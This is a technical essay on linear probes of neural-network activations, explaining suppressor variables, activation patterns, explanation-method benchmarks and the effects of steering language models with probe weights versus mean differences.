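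Part of the factor of two comes from the units. Channel 2 varies much less than channel 1, so it needs a larger weight to have the same effect on the score. If we divide each channel by its overall standard deviation before training, as many researchers do with activations, the weight on channel 2 falls to 0.43 times the weight on channel 1. A suppressor can still have the largest weight after this rescaling. In the example with ten informative dimensions, if every source of variation has variance 1, the suppressor's weight is still almost six times as large as any other.

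Training usually reaches such weights gradually. Suppose we label the classes +1 and −1, start with both weights at zero and repeatedly take a small step that reduces the squared error. The first step depends only on how each channel covaries with the label, so it leaves the weight on channel 2 at zero. Once channel 1 has some weight, its noise enters the score. The error is then correlated with channel 2, so the weight on channel 2 starts to grow. With a step size of 0.1, the weights are about (0.46, 0.09) after ten steps, (0.53, 0.78) after a hundred and (0.56, 1.12) after five hundred, which is close to the final ratio of 1 to 2. The useful channel gets most of its weight within ten steps, but the cancelling weight takes hundreds of steps to develop. Stopping early therefore leaves some of the noise uncancelled, much as a ridge penalty does.

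### When there is nothing to cancel

A dimension without a mean difference gets zero weight if its noise is uncorrelated with the noise in every other dimension. Its weight can also be zero when the noise is correlated. For example, suppose its noise has a positive covariance with the noise in h₁ and an equally large negative covariance with the noise in h₂. If the probe gives h₁ and h₂ the same weight, these covariances cancel when the probe adds h₁ and h₂, so the dimension cannot help remove the noise that remains.

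The whole weight vector w points along the mean difference Δμ when Δμ is an *eigenvector* of Σ_W, meaning that multiplying Δμ by Σ_W changes its length but not its direction. If Σ_W Δμ = eΔμ, then Σ_W⁻¹Δμ = Δμ/e, so w and Δμ are parallel. The noise along the line between the two class means is then uncorrelated with the noise in every perpendicular direction, so none of those directions can help to predict it.

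For a given concept, the probe and the mean difference point in the same direction if the mean difference is an eigenvector of the noise covariance, however uneven the noise is in other directions. If the noise is equal and uncorrelated in all dimensions, every vector is an eigenvector, so the two coincide for every concept. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) states that they coincide only for noise of this kind, which is true if the claim covers every possible concept, but not if it covers just one.

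The angle between w and Δμ is always less than 90 degrees, because w·Δμ is proportional to ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ, which is positive. Kantorovich's inequality gives the exact limit. If κ is the largest noise variance in any direction divided by the smallest, the cosine between w and Δμ is at least 2√κ/(1 + κ). In the example of Haufe and colleagues, κ is about 20, so the minimum cosine is 0.43, and the actual cosine is 0.45. With κ = 10,000 the minimum is 0.02, which would make the vectors almost perpendicular. A large difference in noise variance between directions therefore makes a lot of cancellation possible, but the actual amount depends on the direction of Δμ.

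When several dimensions are informative, correlated noise can help or hurt. Take two dimensions whose noise has variance 1 and whose class means both differ by d. The best score separates the classes by d√(2/(1 + c)) standard deviations, where c is the correlation of the noise. This is 1.41d for c = 0, but 2d for c = −0.5 and only 1.15d for c = 0.5. Adding the two dimensions cancels some of the noise when the correlation is negative, as in reciprocal suppression, but reinforces it when the correlation is positive.

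The statistician Cochran also concluded, in *On the Performance of the Linear Discriminant Function* (1964), that positive correlations are generally harmful and negative ones helpful. He then examined twelve well-known numerical examples and found that most of their correlations were positive. It was usually safe to drop a group of individually weak variables before computing the discriminant, except for any that had negative correlations with most of the good ones. His survey suggests that large gains from weak variables were uncommon in the data statisticians worked with at the time. It is weaker evidence about activations, where thousands of dimensions can each remove a little noise.

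### The choice of axes

Whether a probe has any suppressor dimensions depends on the axes we use to describe the activations. We can always rotate the axes so that the noise along each one is uncorrelated with the noise along the others. These new axes are the *principal components* of the within-class noise (the eigenvectors of Σ_W). The probe's weight on each new axis is the mean difference along that axis divided by the noise variance. An axis with no mean difference therefore gets a weight of zero, so no suppressors remain.

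The second example of Haufe and colleagues looks quite different after this rotation:

| Axis, in the original channels | Noise variance | Mean difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.95, −0.30) | 1.11 | 2.86 | 2.6 |
| (0.30, 0.95) | 0.057 | 0.89 | 15.8 |

Both axes now carry information about the class, and each weight has the same sign as the mean difference along its axis. The probe relies mostly on the second axis, where the classes are closer together but the noise is much weaker. It gives every activation the same score as before. In the original channels it appeared to subtract noise, but here it appears to favor the less noisy of two measurements.

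Describing the same data with different variables can also create a suppressor. Suppose two dimensions have uncorrelated noise with variances of 4 and 1, and the concept raises both by the same amount. The best weights are proportional to (1, 4), which favours the less noisy dimension. If we instead describe the data by the sum of the two dimensions and their difference (first minus second), the concept changes only the sum. But the first dimension's larger noise affects both the sum and the difference, so the difference is a suppressor for the sum and gets a negative weight.

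To describe cancellation without reference to individual dimensions, split the weight vector into a part along Δμ and a part perpendicular to it:

w = aΔμ + w⊥, where w⊥·Δμ = 0.

The score is then aΔμ·h + w⊥·h, plus the constant. The second term has the same average in both classes, so it helps the probe only by cancelling some of the variance in the first term. In the second example of Haufe and colleagues, the parallel part is (1, 0) and the perpendicular part is (0, 2). The same split applies to a probe in which every dimension is informative on its own. Such a probe has no suppressor variables in Horst's sense, but most of its weight vector can still serve to cancel noise.

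This description does not change when the axes are rotated, but it does change when some of them are stretched, because stretching alters which directions are perpendicular. For example, *whitening* rescales the activations so that the noise is uncorrelated and has the same variance in all directions. The weight vector is then parallel to the mean difference, and w⊥ is zero. The noise is still cancelled, but during the preparation of the data rather than by the weights. The size of w⊥ and the angle between a probe and a mean difference therefore depend on the units of the activations, so anyone reporting them has to specify those units.

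### What changes with the training loss

Researchers usually train probes as logistic regressions, and sometimes as least-squares or maximum-margin classifiers. Few use Fisher's formula, so it matters how far the derivation applies to these other methods.

Fisher's formula exactly maximizes his ratio for two classes with distributions of any shape, as long as Σ_W has an inverse. But the ratio depends only on means and covariances, and maximizing it does not always minimize the number of errors. It does when both classes are Gaussian (bell-shaped in every direction) with the same covariance matrix. The logarithm of the ratio of their densities at an activation h is then ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹h plus a constant, because the squared terms are the same for both classes and cancel. Fisher's score therefore ranks activations in the same order as the density ratio. As Sadeghi and Becker point out, no other score,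 linear or not, has a higher AUROC in this case.

If the classes have different covariances, the formula can give a suppressor no weight. Suppose the noise in channel 2, the suppressor, has a correlation of +0.8 with the noise in channel 1 in one class and −0.8 in the other. If the classes have equal sizes and variances, these correlations average to zero in Σ_W, so channel 2 gets no weight, even though a non-linear classifier could still use it.

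Least squares and Fisher's discriminant give the same weights, up to their length, provided the covariance matrices have inverses. This holds exactly, even in a small sample, and requires no assumption about the distributions. A least-squares probe satisfies Σ_h w = Cov(h, y), where Σ_h is the total covariance of the activations and Cov(h, y) lists the covariance of each dimension with the label. When the label has two values, Cov(h, y) points along Δμ. The total covariance differs from Σ_W because it includes the variation between the class means, which Fel and colleagues note is a single term along Δμ. For Fisher's weights, Σ_W w points along Δμ, and adding this term keeps the result along Δμ, so the same weights solve the least-squares problem once rescaled. Haufe and colleagues prove the equivalence for a particular coding of the labels.

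Logistic regression satisfies a similar condition at its optimum. Let p be the probability the probe gives to the concept, and let y be the label, 1 or 0. At the optimum, the average of (y − p)hⱼ is zero for every dimension j, so no dimension can predict the remaining errors in the probabilities. For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, the true log-odds are a linear function of the activation with weights Σ_W⁻¹Δμ. With unlimited data and no penalty, logistic regression finds exactly these weights.

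In this Gaussian setting, the choice of loss hardly affects the direction of the weights. The scores of the two classes form two bell curves of equal width. At a fixed width, moving the curves further apart lowers any loss that favors high scores for one class and low scores for the other. The best weights must therefore give the largest distance between the curves relative to their width, which is again Fisher's criterion. This covers logistic regression and the *hinge loss* of support vector machines, which penalizes examples that lie on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it.

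Real activations need not be Gaussian, and in a finite sample, some weight vector may separate all the training examples. If so, one can choose the *maximum-margin* classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest example on either side. This classifier depends only on the nearest examples and is found without computing a covariance, but it can still cancel noise. For the four reviews from the first section, its weights are proportional to (1, −1), the same direction that least squares gives. These weights give both positive reviews one score and both negative reviews another, so the scores do not vary within either class.

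The two methods give different weights when two more positive reviews are added at (9, 3) and (5, 1). Dimension 2 still has a mean of 2 in both classes. The new reviews are easy to classify because they lie far on the correct side of the boundary, so the maximum-margin weights remain proportional to (1, −1). But the reviews change the covariances, which moves the least-squares weights to (1, −1.33) and increases the suppressor's weight by a third relative to the other weight.

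When the training examples are separable, logistic regression without a penalty has no finite optimum, because scaling up weights that separate the classes always reduces the loss. Sadeghi and Becker note that in the common situation where the classes are separable and there are fewer examples than dimensions, a trained logistic probe tends towards the maximum-margin direction as its penalty shrinks to zero. Σ_W has no inverse in that situation, so Fisher's formula needs a ridge penalty. Sadeghi and Becker therefore restrict their conclusions to vectors computed from the penalized formula and do not extend them to trained probes.

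Even the choice of software can affect the weights. Wilming, Budding and colleagues trained two logistic regressions without a penalty on the same artificial data, one with a standard statistics library and one as a single-layer neural network. The classes were Gaussian with equal covariances, and in theory the two programs should have found the same classifier, but their weight vectors differed slightly.

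## Why large weights do not show where a concept is encoded

A map of a probe's largest weights can highlight a dimension that contains nothing about the concept, like the second channel in the example of Haufe and colleagues, which gets twice the weight of the informative one. It can also miss a dimension that does carry information. By the formula for two predictors, a dimension that correlates 0.3 with the label gets a weight of zero if it also correlates 0.6 with a dimension whose own correlation with the label is 0.5. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who uses classifier weights to decide where to cut and could make both mistakes in one operation. They conclude that if two channels have non-zero weights, the only safe inference is that at least one of them contains the signal.

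### Forward and backward models

Haufe and colleagues trace these mistakes to a confusion between two kinds of model. A *forward model* describes how a signal appears in the data. For one concept it has the form

h = as + ε,

where s is the strength of the signal in an example, the vector a lists how much each dimension changes when s rises by one, and ε is everything else in the activation. A *backward model* goes from the data to the signal by computing an estimate w·h. A probe is a backward model.

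The entry aⱼ depends only on how the signal affects dimension j, so it stays the same if we add other dimensions to the data. But the weight wⱼ may change completely, because the new dimensions may duplicate the information in dimension j or share its noise.

The weights have to both amplify the signal and suppress the noise. If they only had to amplify the signal, the best weight vector of a given length would point along a. To suppress noise, the vector has to turn away from a until it is nearly perpendicular to the directions in which the noise is strongest. Each weight is a compromise between the two tasks, so its size and sign do not show how much of it serves each one.

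### Turning weights into an activation pattern

A probe's weights can still be converted into a forward model. Subtract the mean from every dimension and from the score, so that the constant drops out and s = w·h. Then look for the vector a in h = as + ε, using the probe's own score as the signal. To settle which a to choose, Haufe and colleagues require the remainder ε to have no correlation with the score. Multiplying both sides by s and averaging over the examples then gives

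Cov(h, s) = a Var(s),

because the average of εs is zero. Just as Σ_W w lists each dimension's covariance with the score within a class, Σ_h w lists its covariance with the score over all examples. Therefore

a = Σ_h w / Var(s).

This vector is the probe's *activation pattern*. Each entry is the slope of a regression that predicts one activation dimension from the score. Dividing by the score's variance changes only the vector's length, so we can skip the division when only the direction matters.

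In the pilot example, the verbal test is a suppressor, and its entry in the pattern is zero because the regression subtracts just enough of the verbal score to make the prediction uncorrelated with it. The best prediction was 0.78 times the mechanical score minus 0.47 times the verbal score, and the two tests correlated 0.6. The prediction's covariance with the verbal test is therefore 0.78 × 0.6 − 0.47, which is zero apart from rounding. Its covariance with the mechanical test is 0.78 − 0.47 × 0.6, or about 0.5. The resulting pattern, (0.5, 0), lists the tests' original correlations with flying.

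For the optimal two-class probe, the pattern always points along the mean difference. The previous section showed that such a probe satisfies Σ_W w = kΔμ. The total covariance adds the variation between the class means, which is p(1 − p)ΔμΔμᵀ if a share p of the examples has the concept. Putting the two together,

Σ_h w = Σ_W w + p(1 − p)(w·Δμ)Δμ = [k + p(1 − p)(w·Δμ)]Δμ.

The expression in square brackets is a single number, so the pattern is proportional to Δμ. In the two-channel example with weights (1, 2), the class means differ by 3 in channel 1, which adds 9/4 = 2.25 to that channel's variance of 1.02. The pattern is then

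[3.27, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15] × (1, 2) = (2.67, 0),

which is proportional to (1, 0). The useless channel has disappeared from the map.

This result also limits how much one can learn from the pattern. A least-squares probe satisfies Σ_h w = Cov(h, y), so its pattern is proportional to the covariance of each dimension with the label, which anyone with the labels could compute without training a probe. Haufe and colleagues also say that the probe predicts better than any single channel, but its pattern adds nothing to a channel-by-channel analysis. A pattern is more useful when the labels are missing, because one can compute it from a probe's scores on unlabelled activations, or when the aim is to find out what an existing probe responds to.

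We can read the weights as a pattern only if the dimensions are uncorrelated. The covariance matrix is then diagonal, so each pattern entry is the weight multiplied by that dimension's variance. The weights and the pattern have the same zeros and signs, but their relative sizes match only if the variances are equal. Making the weights sparse, by penalizing the sum of their absolute values until most are zero, doesn't help, because a sparse weight vector can extract a signal that appears in many dimensions, and many non-zero weights may be needed to extract a signal that appears in only one.

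### Tests with a known answer

Researchers have tested these claims on artificial data because nobody knows beforehand which dimensions of real activations contain the concept. Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 channels in an 8 × 8 grid, with the signal in the upper left and lower left corners and a distractor in the upper left and upper right. The data were 10 per cent signal, 60 per cent distractor and 30 per cent other noise. For each of 100 datasets of 1,000 measurements, they trained logistic classifiers and correlated each resulting map with the true signal pattern.

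| Map | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, penalty on absolute values | 0.65 |
| Weights, ridge penalty | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each channel with the label | 0.87 |
| Covariance of each channel with the label | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Activation patterns | 0.96 to 0.99 |

All the classifiers put large weights on the upper right corner, where there was no signal. Those weights hardly changed between datasets and would have been statistically significant. A significance test only shows that a weight did not arise by chance in the sample, which is also true of a suppressor's weight.

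Brain recordings allow a weaker check, which is whether a map is physically plausible. The signal from an electrical source in the brain spreads smoothly over the scalp. The same group recorded a volunteer sitting with closed eyes and separated the recording into components with strong alpha rhythms. For the five strongest components, a single source in the brain reproduced the patterns with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, but the best single source for the weights reached correlations of only 0.27 to 0.56. All five weight maps peaked over the centre of the head, even though three of the components came from the back of it.

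Wilming, Budding and colleagues used the same layout of signal and distractor to test methods from explainable AI, which assign an importance score to each input of a model. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 small images at each of five signal strengths and trained logistic regressions on 800 images from each. They then measured how well each method's scores separated the pixels that contained signal from those that did not. At the highest signal strength, where the classifiers were almost always right, activation patterns came close to a perfect AUROC of 1. So did FIRM, a measure of how much the model's expected output varies with one feature. Three other methods levelled off at about 0.6, barely above guessing:

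- LIME, which fits a linear model around a single input and reads off its weights
- permutation importance, which shuffles one feature and counts the additional errors
- empirical model reliance, which does the same with the loss in place of the errors

SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide a prediction among the features, did moderately well. So did layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network. Some methods rated the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor, above the lower left corner, which contained only the signal. The confusion got worse in a second experiment, where the signal appeared only in the corner it shared with the distractor. A classifier then has no pixels that contain the signal alone, so it depends more on the suppressors.

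The data in this benchmark were linear and Gaussian, and a pixel counted as important if it had a statistical relation to the label. Covariance with the label detects exactly that, so the success of the patterns was close to guaranteed. The failures of the other methods are more informative, and Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues explain many of them with formulas. They use one informative feature and one suppressor with correlated noise and derive what each method assigns to the two. For a noise correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, their formulas give these values:

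| Method | Informative feature | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Setting a feature's weight to zero | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Shuffling a feature | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Activation pattern | above 0 | 0 |
| FIRM | above 0 | 0 |

Shuffling the suppressor worsens the classifier's performance because the shuffled values no longer match the noise in the informative feature. The classifier then adds new noise instead of cancelling the existing noise. LIME reproduces the weights of a linear classifier, so it also gives the suppressor a non-zero weight. Integrated gradients, which add up a model's sensitivity along a path from a blank input, give the suppressor a non-zero score too. A counterfactual explanation, the smallest change to an input that alters the decision, always includes a change to the suppressor when the noise is correlated.

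In methods that use Shapley values, the game-theoretic rule behind SHAP, the credit a suppressor gets depends on what the method divides among the features. If we divide R² and fit a new regression for each set of predictors, the verbal test in the pilot example adds nothing when it comes first and 0.14 when it comes after the mechanical test, so its share is the average, 0.07. If we fit only the full regression and split its R² into products of weight and correlation, the verbal test gets zero because its correlation with the outcome is zero.

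### From linear probes to whole networks

Any weighted sum in a neural network could include weights that cancel noise. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposes estimating a pattern for every neuron. Many explanation methods work back from a network's output to its input through the weights of each layer. The paper's PatternNet method uses the patterns in place of the weights, and a variant, PatternAttribution, uses the product of each weight and its pattern entry. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) shows that a programmer can turn one method into the other by changing only the parameters of the backward pass.

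Both did very well in the benchmark of Wilming, Budding and colleagues, but they were tested on a single-layer network, where PatternNet amounts to the ordinary activation pattern. The results are therefore little evidence of how they perform on deep networks. It was also worrying that the maps for individual images looked like the map for the whole dataset and barely resembled the images they were supposed to explain.

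PatternLocal, a later method, aims to explain single inputs without this drawback. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) describe it in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. It starts with a linear approximation of the model around one input, for example from LIME, and then uses regression to estimate how the features near that input vary with the approximation's output. The regression gives nearby examples more influence than distant ones, and uses a reduced set of features and a penalty to keep the estimates stable. Gjølbye and colleagues report that, after an extensive search over settings, PatternLocal consistently beat other methods on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark with non-linear tasks, and assigned less importance to irrelevant features. They also applied it to brain recordings of imagined movements, where they could judge only whether the maps looked physiologically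 plausible.

### Two meanings of importance

One objection is that a method is right to call a suppressor important, because the classifier would do worse without it. Janzing and colleagues defended a related position in 2020, arguing that SHAP should be computed from averages that ignore the correlations between features. In the two-feature problem, this version gives the suppressor a score equal to its weight times its value. Wilming, Budding and colleagues accept that a map of what influences a model can help with debugging.

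People can draw wrong conclusions when they read such a map as a description of the world. In the earlier example of a diagnosis that corrects blood pressure for age, a doctor who sees that age is important to the model may conclude that age affects the risk of disease. A doctor who knows that it doesn't may decide that the model is faulty, when it is correct. *Explainable AI needs formalization* argues that experts therefore can't use such maps in any straightforward way to validate a model.

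A probe's weights correctly describe how it computes its score, so they are the right thing to inspect to find out why the probe fails on a new kind of text. The pattern or the mean difference shows which dimensions vary with the concept.

### A measurement on 150 probes

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) checked how far apart the two are in language models because they wanted a direction that separates two kinds of activation. They gave LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B questions from 25 tasks, once with instructions to reason step by step and once with instructions to answer directly. They then copied single activations from the reasoning run into the last position of the direct prompt. They called an activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it did not.

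They trained a logistic probe with a ridge penalty to predict this label for each task at each of three late layers in each model, for a total of 150 probes. At the middle layer, the average AUROC on held-out questions was 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen. To measure stability, they trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and used the two least similar versions.

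| Median cosine | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern and mean difference | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weights and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Weights, two least similar versions | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Pattern, two least similar versions | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The 0.99 in the first row is largely expected, because a least-squares probe would give exactly 1 for any activations. A logistic probe with a penalty has no such guarantee, so the measurement shows that these probes stay close to the least-squares case. It does not independently confirm that either vector shows where the model represents the distinction.

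Cosines of 0.30 and 0.23 correspond to angles of about 73 and 77 degrees. Mehrafarin and Konstas attribute them to noise cancellation, which is plausible, but other causes, such as unequal variance, can also produce a low cosine. Suppose two dimensions have uncorrelated noise, so there is no shared noise to cancel. The noise has standard deviations of 10 and 1, and the class means differ by 10 and 1. The best weights are proportional to each mean difference divided by its noise variance, which gives (0.1, 1). Their cosine with the mean difference, (10, 1), is only 0.20. If each dimension is first divided by its noise standard deviation, both vectors become (1, 1) and the cosine is 1. The measurement on the 150 probes uses the original units, and Mehrafarin and Konstas standardize the activations for training partly because a few dimensions vary much more than the rest. The units may therefore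 explain part of the low cosines.

Estimation error is another possible cause, and the five versions of each probe allow a rough estimate of it. Any two versions share three of their four training folds, and so about three quarters of their error variance. If errors from different folds are independent and add up, the cosine between two versions is 1 minus a quarter of the error's share of the weight vector's squared length. For LLaMA, a cosine of 0.82 implies an error share of 0.18/0.25, or 72 per cent. For Qwen, the share is 64 per cent. Even if the true weights pointed exactly along the mean difference, errors of that size would reduce the cosine between the estimated weights and the mean difference to about 0.53 for LLaMA and 0.60 for Qwen.

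The measured cosines are lower than that, so error is probably not the whole explanation, though it could be a large part of it. The estimate is crude because it treats medians over many probes as if they belonged to one probe, and because using the least similar pair exaggerates the error. But it shows that two versions can look similar, with a cosine above 0.8, mainly because they shared most of their training data.

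A direct test would compute the scores on new questions with and without w⊥, the part of the weight vector perpendicular to the mean difference. If w⊥ cancels real noise, including it will make the scores within each class vary less, relative to the distance between the classes. If it is mostly estimation error, including it will make them vary more. Mehrafarin and Konstas compare only the directions of the vectors, which cannot distinguish noise cancellation from estimation error.

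### When the pattern and the mean difference mislead

The pattern excludes a distractor only if the distractor is unrelated to the label. Suppose the true statements in a dataset tend to be longer than the false ones. Let z be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let length be ℓ = 0.5z + v, where v is variation unrelated to truth. Dimension 1 contains both truth and length, h₁ = z + ℓ, and dimension 2 contains only length, h₂ = ℓ. The weights (1, −1) cancel length and recover truth exactly. The mean difference between true and false statements is (3, 1), and the pattern of this perfect probe points in the same direction, so both include the length dimension.

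A distractor with a large amplitude can even dominate the map. If the network represents length on a scale ten times larger, so that h₂ = 10ℓ, the mean difference becomes (3, 10), and the largest entry is on the dimension that does not encode truth. Haufe and colleagues describe the same problem in brain recordings, where a strong artefact slightly related to the task can outweigh a weak neural signal. They suggest looking at correlations with the label instead, since a correlation does not depend on amplitude. However, noise lowers correlations. In their simulation, the correlation map nearly lost the corner where the signal and the distractor overlapped, so it scored 0.87, lower than the covariance map.

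The best remedy is to collect balanced data. If true and false statements have the same distribution of lengths, the mean difference in the example becomes (2, 0). When balancing is impossible but the distractor is known, one can train a second probe for it and compute both patterns together. The general formula of Haufe and colleagues is

A = Σ_h W Σ_s⁻¹,

where the columns of W are the weight vectors of the probes and Σ_s is the covariance of their scores. Each column of A then shows how the dimensions vary with one score while the other scores stay fixed. With a truth probe (1, −1) and a length probe (0, 1), the pattern for truth comes out as (1, 0), as it should. This works here because dimension 2 measures length perfectly. In practice, strongly correlated signals are hard to separate, and no analysis of the data can tell whether two of them go together by nature or because of a badly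 designed experiment.

A probe can also have this problem. It ignores or subtracts the length dimension only because truth can be decoded from the other dimension without using length as evidence. If every dimension encoded truth weakly and noisily, the best probe for this dataset would use length to predict truth, and it would fail on a dataset where the two are related differently.

A pattern can also mislead when the probe is poor. The formula calculates the pattern from the probe's score, so the pattern shows what the score varies with, whether or not that is the concept. In the two-channel example, a probe with weights (0, 1) depends only on the useless channel and does no better than chance. Its pattern is (−0.30, 0.15). The larger entry is on the informative channel, but it has the wrong sign and comes only from the correlated noise. Haufe and colleagues therefore recommend checking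 a probe's accuracy on new data before interpreting its pattern.

A heavy ridge penalty can also distort the pattern of an otherwise good probe. For a least-squares probe, the pattern becomes Σ_h(Σ_h + λI)⁻¹Δμ up to length, where I is the identity matrix. As λ grows, the pattern's direction approaches that of Σ_hΔμ, which emphasizes dimensions with high variance. Suppose the concept raises two dimensions by 1 each, and their uncorrelated noise has variances of 100 and 1. Under a very heavy penalty, the first entry of the pattern is 67 times the second. In this limit the weights, rather than the pattern, point along the mean difference, which is the reverse of the usual situation. Moderate penalties, however, often make a probe's score more accurate and so improve the pattern too.

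Some concepts are not visible in either vector. If a concept is present whenever two dimensions have the same sign, and each dimension is positive half of the time in both classes, the class means are equal. Wilming, Budding and colleagues point out that image recognition can work like this, because objects of every class can appear in the same places and only the relations between pixels distinguish them. A network can therefore use a dimension for a concept even if the mean difference in that dimension is zero.

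### Association and causation

Even a perfect map of associations does not show what causes what. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) argue in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* that the causal claims a model supports depend on two things. The first is whether it is an encoding or a decoding model (a forward or a backward model trained with labels). The second is whether the label stands for a stimulus, which comes before the brain activity, or a response, which comes after it. Of the four combinations, only an encoding model of a stimulus allows an unambiguous causal interpretation.

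For a language model, the label is a stimulus if the researcher controls it through the input, for instance by presenting matched reviews that differ only in sentiment. A difference between the class means is then an effect of sentiment on the activation. The labels of Mehrafarin and Konstas are closer to responses, because they depend on the model's answer after it receives the activation. A dimension could differ between recovering and failed activations because it helps produce the right answer, or because it varies with another dimension that does.

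Weichwald and colleagues also find that we can learn more about causes from encoding and decoding models trained on the same data than from either model alone. For example, a dimension with a large weight could be informative or a suppressor, and a dimension with a mean difference of zero could be a suppressor or irrelevant. A dimension with both is a good candidate for a suppressor, provided that the weight remains large on new data.

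Even if the input affects a dimension, later layers may not use that dimension. The network might read it, ignore it or, like the probe, subtract it from something else. *Explainable AI needs formalization* makes a similar point about counterfactual explanations, which may recommend changing a suppressor even though doing so would not affect the real outcome. In the blood pressure example, changing the patient's recorded age could change the diagnosis without affecting whether the patient has the disease.

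To learn what a dimension does, researchers have to change it and observe the result. Haufe and colleagues mention that optogenetics, which uses light to switch neurons on and off, reverses the usual roles. The experimenter controls the brain activity, and the behaviour becomes the data that a forward model must explain. Steering is the same kind of experiment on a language model, in which researchers set the activation and record how the output changes.

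## What happens when probe weights are added to activations

Steering with a probe's weights means adding αw to the activation. The weight vector has a part aΔμ along the mean difference and a part w⊥ perpendicular to it, so

αw = αaΔμ + αw⊥.

The part of the probe weights along Δμ moves the activation in the direction in which the classes differ. The perpendicular part, w⊥, cancels noise in the probe's score because w⊥·h varies with the noise. But steering adds the same αw⊥ to every activation, whether or not there is noise to cancel.

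The earlier classifier has features x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η and weights (1, −1). The probe subtracts 5 when the distractor η is 5 and nothing when η is 0, but steering lowers x₂ by α in both cases. Because steering shifts every example by the same amount, the variance of the noise doesn't change.

The two features become z + η + α and η − α. An example with a concept strength of z + 2α and a distractor of η − α would have the same features, so the step has raised the concept by 2α and lowered the distractor by α. In the pilot story, adding points to a candidate's mechanical score and taking the same number off the verbal score gives the scores of someone with more mechanical ability who reads less well. If the distractor is something the network uses, such as the length or formality of a text, steering towards the concept may change that too.

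### How far the activation moves

The two-channel example of Haufe and colleagues, with weights proportional to (1, 2), shows how large the unwanted shift in activations can be. They did not use the example for steering, so the figures here are calculated from their means and covariances, not measured.

The class means are 3 apart in channel 1 and equal in channel 2, so the average scores of the two classes differ by w·Δμ = 3. Suppose we choose α to change the score by the same amount. A step αw raises the score by α(w·w) = 5α, so α is 0.6 and the step is (0.6, 1.2). Channel 1 moves by only a fifth of the distance between its class means. Channel 2 moves by 1.2, although the concept does not affect it. Its noise has a standard deviation of √0.15 ≈ 0.39 within each class, so the shift is about 3.1 standard deviations. Moving channel 1 by the full 3 would move channel 2 by 6.

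| Step | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 2 in standard deviations | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Weights, normal score gap | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 3 |
| Weights, whole gap in channel 1 | 3 | 6 | 15.5 | 15 |

The factor of a fifth comes from a general rule. To change the score by w·Δμ, the strength has to be α = (w·Δμ)/|w|², where |w| is the length of w. The share of the gap that the step closes is its extent along Δμ divided by the length of Δμ:

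α(w·Δμ)/|Δμ|² = (w·Δμ)²/(|w|²|Δμ|²) = cos²θ,

where θ is the angle between w and Δμ. At a matched change in score, the share of the gap closed is therefore the squared cosine between the two vectors. The rest of the score change, a share of 1 − cos²θ, comes from w⊥.

In the example with four reviews, the cosine was 0.8, so the step along the weights closed 64 per cent of the gap, which is the square of the cosine. In the example where one suppressor cancels the noise of ten informative dimensions, the squared cosine is 1/11, and ten elevenths of the score change comes from the suppressor, which has no information about the label. The median cosines of 0.30 and 0.23 that Mehrafarin and Konstas measured would correspond to about 9 and 5 per cent of the gap. Closing the whole gap with such weights would change the score by 11 or 19 times the normal amount.

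At a matched score, the step along the weights has length |Δμ|cos θ, which is shorter than the mean difference, but the step is large relative to the noise. We can measure a step v by √(vᵀΣ_W⁻¹v), which gives its length in standard deviations and allows for correlations. On this scale, the smallest step that produces a given change in score points along Σ_W w, which for Fisher's weights is the direction of Δμ. In the two-channel example, the mean difference measures 4.6, while the step along the weights measures 5.6 and closes only a fifth of the gap.

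The step moves the average negative activation from (−1.5, 0) to (−0.9, 1.2), where it has the same score as the average positive activation. If the noise is Gaussian, fewer than 1% of positive examples lie that far from the positive average.

The squared cosine, like the cosine, depends on the units. Suppose we divide each channel by its overall standard deviation before training the probe, which gives weights proportional to (1, 0.43). We can convert these weights back to the original units in two ways. If we treat them as a displacement and multiply each entry by its channel's standard deviation, the step closes 84 per cent of the gap at a matched score. If we treat them as weights and divide instead, we get (1, 2) again, and the step closes 20 per cent.

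### Why a higher score does not validate the vector

Adding αw to an activation raises the probe's score by α|w|² for any positive α. This holds for every probe, including one trained on random labels, so the higher score is not evidence that the network now represents the concept more strongly.

Gao and colleagues use the probe both to set the strength of the push and to measure its success. They count a push towards a concept as a success if the probe's probability ends at 0.9999 or above, and a push away if it ends at 0.0001 or below. Success is nearly perfect on all their datasets, as expected when the same probe is used for both. The strengths are more informative, with medians between about 3.6 and 12.4 but some cases as high as 249, so reaching the probe's target can require an extreme change to the activation. They also compare generated text and find stronger control of sentiment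 than with a competing method, at similar quality. This comparison is evidence about steering because it does not depend on the probe's score.

A second probe, trained on different examples from the same dataset, is also a weak check. It has the same noise to cancel, so it will tend to learn similar weights, and adding the first probe's weights to the activations will raise its score too.

### How later layers respond

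A defender of probe weights can reply that the mean difference is not necessarily the best steering direction, because the effect of steering depends on how later layers respond to the changed activation. Suppose a later layer computes a weighted sum r·h, and call r a *reader*. Adding v to h changes this sum by r·v, which is largest for a fixed length of v when v points along r. Cancelling noise should help a network predict text for the same reason it helps a probe classify, so the network's readers may have weights similar to the probe's. If r points in the same direction as w, the probe's weights are the most effective steering vector per unit length, and pushing on the suppressor adds to the change in the reader's output.

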